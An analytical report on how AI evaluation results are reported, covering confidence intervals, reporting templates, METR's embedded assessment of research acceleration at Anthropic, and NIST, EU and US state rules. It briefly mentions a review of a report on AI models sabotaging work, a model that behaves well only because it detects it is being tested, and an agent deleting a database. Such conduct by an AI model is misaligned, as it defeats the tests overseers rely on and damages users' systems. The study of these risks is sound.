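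But published reports often leave out the standard errors. Inspect's log viewer shows one headline number per test, normally the accuracy, and its exported table has the standard error in a separate column, so a report writer can easily copy only the score. The main table of capability scores in Anthropic's September 2026 system card omits standard errors that the company gives later in the document. Few of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed reported any uncertainty, though many of those papers may have used software other than Inspect.

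The default worked somewhat better in the psychology program that printed intervals instead of p values, because authors needed the interval to argue that an effect was real. AI testers, by contrast, have an accuracy score that looks complete without its standard error. A program could print the two together as "75% ± 3", and people would be more likely to copy both.

### Recording a test without filling in a form

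Every Eval Ever, a shared format launched in February 2026, is meant to get more of this information from the software to the public. It comes from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of more than 500 people who study AI evaluation. Converters turn output files from Inspect, the EleutherAI harness and another test suite into records with the same layout. A record can include the score, the settings, the results for individual questions, and whether the tester works for the model's developer.

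Evaluation Cards, the display tool from Reuel and colleagues, combines these records with descriptions of the benchmarks and models. A language model drafts the benchmark descriptions from published sources. The tool also traces each score to a particular test. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 "on MATH" came from MATH-500, a 500-question version run by the ranking site Artificial Analysis.

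Reuel and colleagues chose not to use a form because filling one in by hand repeats work developers have already done for their system cards, and earlier forms of this kind were not widely used. The tool shows an empty field wherever a developer left something out, on the EvalEval Coalition's principle that "Gaps are data," but it doesn't grade developers.

This is a reasonable response to the careless answers on conference checklists, but a converter can only pass on what someone recorded and released. The typical benchmark has about a tenth of the desired information, and the preregistration link field is empty for every benchmark. The converter also can't work with a score that a company announces in a blog post while keeping its files private.

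The tool also fails to account for chance differences being larger on shorter tests. It warns readers whenever two organisations' scores for the same model differ by more than 5%. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly on each of half the questions, and its results on the rest never vary. On a 50-question test, two runs with the same setup would differ by more than 5 percentage points almost half the time. On a 5,000-question test, a gap of 4 points would almost certainly come from a difference in how the organisations ran the test, but readers would get no warning. With the results for each question, the tool could calculate a suitable threshold for each test.

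*Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format that could make uncertainty harder to leave out. A benchmark's author publishes a file that specifies the data, the form the answers must take and the measures to calculate. A tester publishes a second file with the model and its results, and software checks that this file supplies everything the first one requires. If the author listed a standard error among the measures, the software could flag any result without one.

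The paper's own example doesn't do this. It records an accuracy of 25.9% on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test on which guessing would get 25%. With about 14,000 questions, the interval runs from roughly 25.2% to 26.6%, so the model did slightly better than chance, but the file doesn't contain the number needed to show this.

Benjelloun and colleagues think checklists and manual checks take too much work to use on a large scale, so they had a language model write the files for five benchmark papers and asked experts to review them. They also had an AI agent write new code from the descriptions to see whether it could match the published results. This was a feasibility test, and five papers are too few to show how often the method would work. A language model also can't recover a prompt or a standard error that is missing from the paper.

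### Templates that need someone to fill them in

Other proposals still depend on people writing the information down. One is the Audit Card, a template for reporting the circumstances of a test, including who carried it out, what access they had, and who chose and paid them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) bases the template on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. It also scores 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 if it was missing, 1 if covered minimally and 2 if covered fully.

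The average score was 0.86. Reports scored fairly well on what the testers had evaluated (1.25) and how (1.15), but averaged only 0.35 on access and 0.15 on how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Independent evaluators did no better on that last item. The three reports by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests leading AI models, and the three by the UK institute all scored zero on it. These scores measure only how much a report disclosed, so a report on a bad test could still score well.

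EvalCards, which are easy to confuse with Evaluation Cards, are much shorter. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers fill one in for each new model and display it wherever people download or buy the model. The card lists the languages and abilities tested, the benchmarks and the scores, with one column for a standard way of prompting so that readers can compare models. This would help customers who won't read a 200-page system card.

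But the sample card has no column for uncertainty. It lists a score of 72.3% for one small open model on IFEval, a test of about 540 prompts that measures whether models follow instructions. If each prompt counts once, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 76%. A developer could add this in the card's footnotes, but a short standard format should have a column for it. Otherwise buyers may come to think the score alone is enough.

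STREAM, the checklist that Reed and colleagues applied to three developers' reports, is the only one of the three templates that has explicit items for a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. It also includes a sensible way to handle details that companies say are too dangerous to publish. Reed and colleagues counted an omitted detail as reported if the developer explained the omission and an outside party vouched for what was missing.

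| Format | Who or what fills it in | Main contents | Treatment of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Cards | Software, from existing records | Settings, source of each score, gaps | No allowance for chance when comparing scores |
| Croissant Tasks | A language model or the authors | Data, model, measures, results | Possible if the benchmark's author asks for it |
| Audit Cards | The evaluator or developer | Access, payment, review, limitations | Left to guidance on each kind of test |
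| EvalCards | The developer | Scores by ability and language | No column for it |
| STREAM | The developer | Chemical and biological tests | Required, with the number of runs |

Experience with CONSORT suggests that asking developers to complete any of these templates would achieve little unless someone checked their answers against the report. Automatic formats reduce the work, but someone would still need to do that check.

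### METR inside Anthropic

METR tends to state its uncertainty clearly. In an experiment in early 2025, it found that software developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. In a later round (METR, 2026), returning participants took about 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more) and new recruits about 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR warned that the true benefit could be much larger because some developers and tasks had dropped out of the experiment, a source of error that the intervals don't cover.

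METR's bigger problem is access, since it can examine a company's unreleased models and internal data only if the company agrees. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have workspace and equipment at Anthropic, which can still require them to redact some sensitive findings.

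METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks to find out how much faster the company was improving its models than it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It published the results in November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures, which rely on Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

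| METR's analysis | Estimated speed, compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

This is much better than a single number with an interval, because readers can see that the answer depends on the method. The estimate that includes other developers' models falls outside the main interval. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may have been less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

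Some of this care was lost when others retold the findings. The summary of the Associated Press story in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says "around twice as quickly" and gives no range. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of 1.3 to 3 but calls it a confidence interval. According to Bot Mutiny, the range was instead METR's judgement about which values would be unsurprising.

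Readers can't check much of the reasoning either. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this was to protect confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

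METR's access was more useful for checking Anthropic's own claims. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the company's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

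In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The public report's wording was misleading in the same way as treating p = 0.051 and p = 0.049 as different kinds of result. Readers of that report could not have found the mistake, because the information that revealed it was in the private version.

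### What METR can demand

METR can sometimes get a report changed before publication. When it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, Anthropic shared drafts and answered questions. METR says this led to several revisions of both the report and the review. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about GPT-5, which made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

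But METR can't make a company fix a problem or hold back a weak report. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it judged that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. METR could only publish this criticism, whereas a journal editor could have rejected a paper after a similar comment from a referee.

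Gyges (2026) answers "No" to the question in the title *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. The comparison with bank supervisors fails because a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

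Gyges is right about METR's lack of power. The worry about independence is also reasonable, but METR publicly criticised two of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, which suggests it does not simply approve whatever the company writes. It also took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though the company supplied free use of its models. METR described its payment, access and redactions, and so disclosed much of what Staufer and colleagues had found missing from its earlier reports.

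METR would have more influence if several companies accepted the same terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR was able to state that, except where noted, none of them had removed anything important to the report's conclusions. Readers would notice if one of the four refused to take part next time or redacted far more than the others.

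### Ranking sites

Ranking sites such as Artificial Analysis need less cooperation from developers, because they can test a model once it is on sale. They also control who places near the top of a public table, which developers care about. A site could require developers to provide the settings for any score they submit, and could list models as tied when the data can't separate them.

MATH-500 shows why ties matter. A score of 0.994 means 497 right answers out of 500, with a Wilson interval from about 98.3% to 99.8%. A rival with 495 right answers would rank lower, but a two-question difference is very weak evidence that it is worse at mathematics. Developers might dislike losing a narrow first place, but they would have little reason to object to the intervals, since the site would apply the same rule to their rivals.

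A company that reports "75%, interval 72 to 78" may look less sure of its model than a competitor that reports only "76%", and developers can't easily solve this problem alone. If a ranking site calculated intervals for every model, no company would lose by being the first to admit uncertainty. But ranking sites can do little about tests of unreleased models, or about dangerous-capability tests that only the developer can run.

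### Funders and buyers

Funders could put conditions on grants for building benchmarks or testing models. An AI funder could hold back its last payment, as Britain's NIHR does with medical grants, until the team has deposited its results in a shared format, with the number of questions and a standard error for each score. Software could check most of this in seconds, which matters because funders have often failed to enforce their own rules. But like the check for a trial registration number, it would show only that the fields were filled in.

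Such a condition would mainly affect universities and nonprofits. The large developers pay for their own safety tests, so it would influence them only indirectly, for example if they adopted a benchmark that came with good code for calculating intervals. Funders could also pay for the computing that outside evaluators now get free from the companies they assess.

Large customers have more direct influence on developers, and sometimes a practical reason to care about uncertainty. Suppose a hospital is choosing between models A and B from the earlier example, and A costs twice as much. Since A's lead on related questions could be due to chance, the hospital might pay double for a model that is no better. Before signing a contract, it could ask both companies for their results on each question. Confidence intervals seem to have spread in medicine partly because doctors needed to know the size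 of an effect, and they could spread in AI evaluation partly because buyers need to know what they are paying for.

However, customers mostly care whether a model does their own work well. They can test that in a private trial, which gives the public no information. A hospital also has little reason to ask how precisely a developer measured its model's ability to help someone make a weapon, since most of the harm would fall on other people.

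### Why developers might comply anyway

Lack of skill doesn't explain most of the gaps in developers' reports. Staufer and colleagues scored four documents that Google DeepMind released in 2024, and the average scores ranged from 0.56 to 1.44. The company evidently knew how to write a fuller report, but nothing made it do so every time.

Comparison with rivals may be the best voluntary pressure available. Together, the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined at least partly met 16 of STREAM's 23 criteria, far more than any single test did, so each company could improve a lot by copying what a competitor had already published. A safety team that wants to include an interval or a human comparison can also tell its managers that a rival did so without obvious harm.

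Competition also gives companies a reason to keep things secret, as Anthropic's explanation for its redactions shows. A standard error reveals almost nothing a rival could use, so companies should find it easy to share. Their methods for getting the best performance from a model and their internal figures on research speed are much more valuable to competitors. Reputation and comparison are therefore likely to improve the statistics in public tables sooner than they improve access to the evidence behind the most serious safety claims.

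## What can laws and official guidance require of AI evaluation reports?

A government could require AI developers to report confidence intervals, but none of the main rules in force in 2026 clearly does. Official guidance recommends intervals but is voluntary. The binding rules in the European Union and three American states deal mostly with safety plans, incident reports and inspections, and leave developers a lot of freedom over statistics.

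### A draft that is still a draft

In January 2026 NIST, the US measurement agency, published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2), draft guidance on benchmarks that software can grade. The draft, which was open for comment until 31 March, covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that test AI, and hopes they will adopt it voluntarily.

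The third part covers statistics. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), testers should report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark measured. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) adds that the draft distinguishes two sources of chance error, the model's inconsistency from run to run and the choice of questions, and warns that a statistical analysis may miss the effect of other factors, such as the wording of the prompt. The draft also suggests that testers consider publishing the result for each question. A tester who did all this would give readers most of what they need to compare two models properly.

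On 5 December 2026, NIST still listed no final version among its AI news. It has meanwhile worked on other drafts, including Amironesei and Dunietz's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asks for comments by 22 February 2027 on how to measure the extra ability that people gain from AI.

AI 800-2 would remain voluntary even once finished. The NIST centre responsible for it works through voluntary standards and agreements with developers. Its remit, as set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The guidance could still gain some force through government purchasing, because a contract could require standard errors even if no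 law did, and the centre has agreed to support the General Services Administration in evaluating AI that federal agencies might buy.

### What commenters asked for

The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. NIST's draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and precision, but the researchers argue that repeated runs also measure how much results vary from run to run, which an average score doesn't show.

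Suppose two AI agents each complete 70 of 100 tasks on average. The first always completes the same 70. The second has a 70% chance on every task, so it would complete any given task five times in a row only about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). A single run would give both agents similar scores, even though a customer could avoid giving the first agent the 30 tasks it can't do but couldn't predict when the second would fail.

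In a study of 14 leading models, the researchers ran every task five times and found that reliability had improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. They also asked NIST to recommend reporting the worst failures as well as the average, since an accuracy score counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as one error each. Repeating runs and reporting the worst failures both make sense for agents that act without supervision. But five runs cost about five times as much as one, so a strict rule would need some allowance for very long tasks.

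The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other groups also signed, focuses more on what testers measure. The alliance had tested whether language models steer home buyers to different areas by race, and found that manual checks caught errors that automated scoring had missed. The signatories want stricter standards for AI in areas such as housing, lending and health care, with separate results for each legally protected group.

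Reporting results separately for each group would make confidence intervals more necessary. If a model gives a bad recommendation in half of 1,000 trials, the 95% interval extends about 3 percentage points either way. If those trials are split into ten groups of 100, each group's interval extends about 10 points either way. Without intervals, readers could easily mistake chance differences between groups for discrimination, or dismiss real discrimination as chance.

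### Ten governments agree on some advice

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first best-practice guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance, *Best Practice*, is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It builds on NIST's draft and is more specific in places.

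The network recommends using power analysis where possible to calculate in advance how many questions a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. Evaluators who adjust their prompts or scoring along the way should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. They should also keep the questions used for these adjustments separate from those used for the final score. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and holding back 20–30% for the final score.

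Holding back questions protects against flattering results but makes the final score less precise. On a 500-question benchmark, a score of 75% has an interval of about 4 percentage points either way. Scoring the model only on a held-back quarter, or 125 questions, widens that to about 8 points either way. The network notes that the number of questions used for adjustments matters more than the percentage, so an evaluator with a very large benchmark could hold back a bigger share, but the loss of precision is harder to avoid with a small one.

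The network also tells evaluators to report standard errors or intervals, though this advice appears in a debugging list of common problems. It calls preregistration best practice, but only in its glossary, which defines the term more weakly than psychologists do. Evaluators should agree and approve their experiments before they start work on the model, but the definition does not call for a public or dated record, so an outsider could not check whether the plan had changed.

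The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow all of it, report a correct confidence interval and still describe an inconclusive test as reassuring. Medical journals had much the same problem with authors who reported confidence intervals and then ignored them. The guidance also leaves out tests of AI agents, of safeguards and of how much a model helps people do harm. Many of the most serious safety claims depend on these tests.

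### Letting the government run the test

A government can also test models itself. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have never seen (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). Outside researchers can contribute datasets, and developers can submit models. NIST tests every model with the same data and scoring. It is starting with models that handle both images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety video.

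If NIST ran all the tests, using questions that developers hadn't seen, it would address two problems that no reporting rule can fix. Developers couldn't train their models on the questions, and scores would be easier to compare. NIST could also calculate every company's confidence intervals in the same way, as a ranking site does.

But the programme is voluntary, so a developer with a weak model can choose not to take part. NIST would also need to limit or disclose repeat submissions, so that a company could not advertise only its luckiest score. NIST warns that results on the first few datasets can't predict how a model will do in general use. The first three subjects don't include tests for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or making weapons, where a misleading report could do the most damage.

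### The European Union

Europe has the strongest legal powers. The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that could pose large-scale risks, using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The companies' duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to fix problems. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

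The details are in a code of practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission. The legal duty comes from the AI Act, and signing the code is voluntary. A company that signs can use the code to demonstrate that it complies with the Act, according to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way.

An appendix to the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires evaluations to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. Suppose a developer reports that its model gave no harmful help in 300 trials. The result lacks internal validity if the grader missed harmful answers, and external validity if the model behaved well only because it detected the test. It is not reproducible if another team following the same procedure can't get a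 similar result.

A company could hardly show any of these without accounting for chance error, but the three terms don't specify how many trials are enough or which interval to report. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) draws on fields such as psychology and economics to suggest practices that may promote all three. An inspector could use suggestions like these to judge a report, though a company could argue that other methods are just as good.

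The code also requires companies to have outside evaluators test their models. According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company is exempt if it can't find a qualified evaluator, or if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The second exemption depends partly on the two models having comparable benchmark scores, so poor statistics could help a company avoid outside testing.

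Suppose a new model scores 70% on 200 questions about a dangerous skill and the older model scores 62%. If the company treats the scores as separate samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 17 points. The difference is not statistically significant, but the new model could easily be much more capable. The AI Office should accept a claim that the models are similar only if the whole interval lies within a small margin it set in advance. Otherwise, companies could qualify more easily with a small, imprecise test than with a large one.

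Under the code, companies send their full model reports to the AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. The Office can therefore ask for the result on each question even when a company won't publish it, but it may not have enough people to do this often. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff. The Office has also opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI companies, which could help it learn about tests that a company ran but left out of its report.

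### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for dangerous abilities. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outsiders took part. They can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

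The law doesn't mention sample sizes, standard errors or confidence intervals, and nobody has to check the summary before publication. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. But it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a prosecutor would struggle to punish ordinary statistical mistakes, such as presenting 30 trials without a failure as proof of safety when the true failure rate could be nearly 10%.

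SB 53 could still improve statistics indirectly. Developers have to describe how they take national and international standards into account, so a final version of NIST's guidance would give them specific recommendations to follow or to explain not following. They also have to publish and justify important changes to their frameworks. If a framework gives a numerical threshold, readers can therefore find out whether the company moved it after a bad result. They can't make that comparison if the framework says only that the company will use expert judgement.

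New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law. The news site The Paypers reports that it covers developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, and a first violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. A company could meet both requirements without calculating a confidence interval.

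Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028 and could affect statistical reporting more than either of the other state laws, because an outsider will have to look at a company's evidence every year. But if auditors only check that a company followed its own framework, they will have no reason to object to a missing interval unless the framework promised one.

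The possible fines also differ in size. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that revenue, while the European maximum is at least 3%. Either fine deters companies only if they expect to pay it, and nobody has yet paid the American fines for failing to report trial results.

### What could an auditor check cheaply?

Auditors could quickly check several important parts of a report, because each check only requires comparing two records. They can't easily judge whether a test measures the right thing or whether the testers got the best performance out of the model.

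| Item | What the auditor compares | What this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | Questions in the results file and in the report | Questions that the tester dropped |
| Number of runs | Runs in the software's log and in the report | The best of several attempts |
| Interval | The printed interval and a new calculation | A wrong formula or a copying error |
| Threshold | The dates of the plan and of the final test | A threshold that moved after the result |
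| Planned tests | Tests in the plan and in the report | Results that the company left out |

Some errors are visible even without the files. A model that answers 50 questions once each can't score 75%, because that would take 37.5 right answers. An auditor who saw this figure would know that the tester had run the test more than once, given partial credit, dropped some questions or made a mistake.

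Free software can recalculate the intervals. *evalci* (2026) describes a program that takes the results for each question from common testing software and calculates an interval or compares models. The program installs in under five minutes and runs on an ordinary computer. The auditor still has to confirm that the tester grouped related questions correctly, which requires some knowledge of the benchmark.

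Auditors can check a random sample of results instead of recalculating all of them. If a report contains 200 results and 20 are wrong, checking 15 at random gives about an 80% chance of finding at least one error. An auditor who finds one could then look at the rest more closely. A company that doesn't know which results the auditor will choose has a reason to get all of them right.

The last two items in the table are harder to check because doing so requires a plan that someone outside the company received before testing began. A company could also hide a bad run by leaving it out of the log. Comparing the log with records of computing use might expose a large missing run but would probably not catch a small one.

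### The case against compulsion

The most common objection is that AI testing changes too quickly for legal standards. During the drafting of the European code, companies complained that detailed requirements would lock in current methods. Statisticians also disagree about the right calculation, and NIST's work on statistical models shows that two testers can report different intervals from the same data and both be right.

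This is a good argument against writing a formula or a fixed sample size into law. It is a weaker argument against requiring companies to report the number of questions and runs, explain how they calculated the uncertainty, and keep the result for each question, because someone can apply a better method to the stored results if one appears later. The AI Act's reference to the "state of the art" also lets the standard change without a new vote.

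Companies have good reasons to keep some details of their evaluations secret. A detailed report on a biological test could help someone make a weapon, and published questions could end up in the next model's training data. But an auditor can check every item in the table without reading the questions, using a results file that lists only a code for each question, the group it belongs to, and whether the model got it right.

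Legal requirements could also produce reports that comply with the law but are useless to readers. Something similar has happened in economics. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, cite a 2006 study of the *Journal of Money, Credit, and Banking*, which by then required data sharing. The journal's archive had files for only 68 of the 266 articles that should have had them, and researchers could replicate 14 of the 62 they examined. A legal requirement for confidence intervals could fail in the same way if nobody checked them.

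AI regulators have one advantage over that journal and over the FDA, which has to track thousands of trials. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, so even a small office could examine some of each company's results every year.

If every published score had to meet a legal standard, companies might publish fewer tests, because leaving out whatever the law didn't require would save work and reduce their legal exposure. Regulators could limit this by naming the risks that companies must test for and requiring them to list every test they planned. Regulators would have less control over tests that companies now publish voluntarily, and readers might lose some of those.

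Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams want governments to demand higher standards in AI research, and favour preregistration, larger samples and the publication of negative results. They argue that policymakers can't tell reliable AI research from unreliable research, and that companies can exploit this confusion to influence regulation. The growing amount of research adds to the problem, since annual publications in computing rose by 72% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 26% in medicine.

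Their evidence mostly concerns what went wrong in economics, psychology and cancer research, and they are more confident that preregistration fixed it than the studies of preregistration justify. They acknowledge that preregistration can lengthen projects and stress researchers. They also expect conferences and journals to require it, which would not affect the reports that developers publish themselves. Their argument about policymakers is strongest for those reports, because the developer knows far more about the model than anyone in government.

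The cost to small developers is a reasonable worry, but the American laws mostly avoid it by applying to large companies. Calculating an interval costs almost nothing once the results exist. Running more trials can be expensive, especially for outside evaluators, and the international network says it is still unclear which practices these evaluators should put first when money is short. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams suggest that governments give researchers free access to publicly funded computing. Without such support, a rule requiring five runs of every test could leave most of the testing to the companies that build the models.
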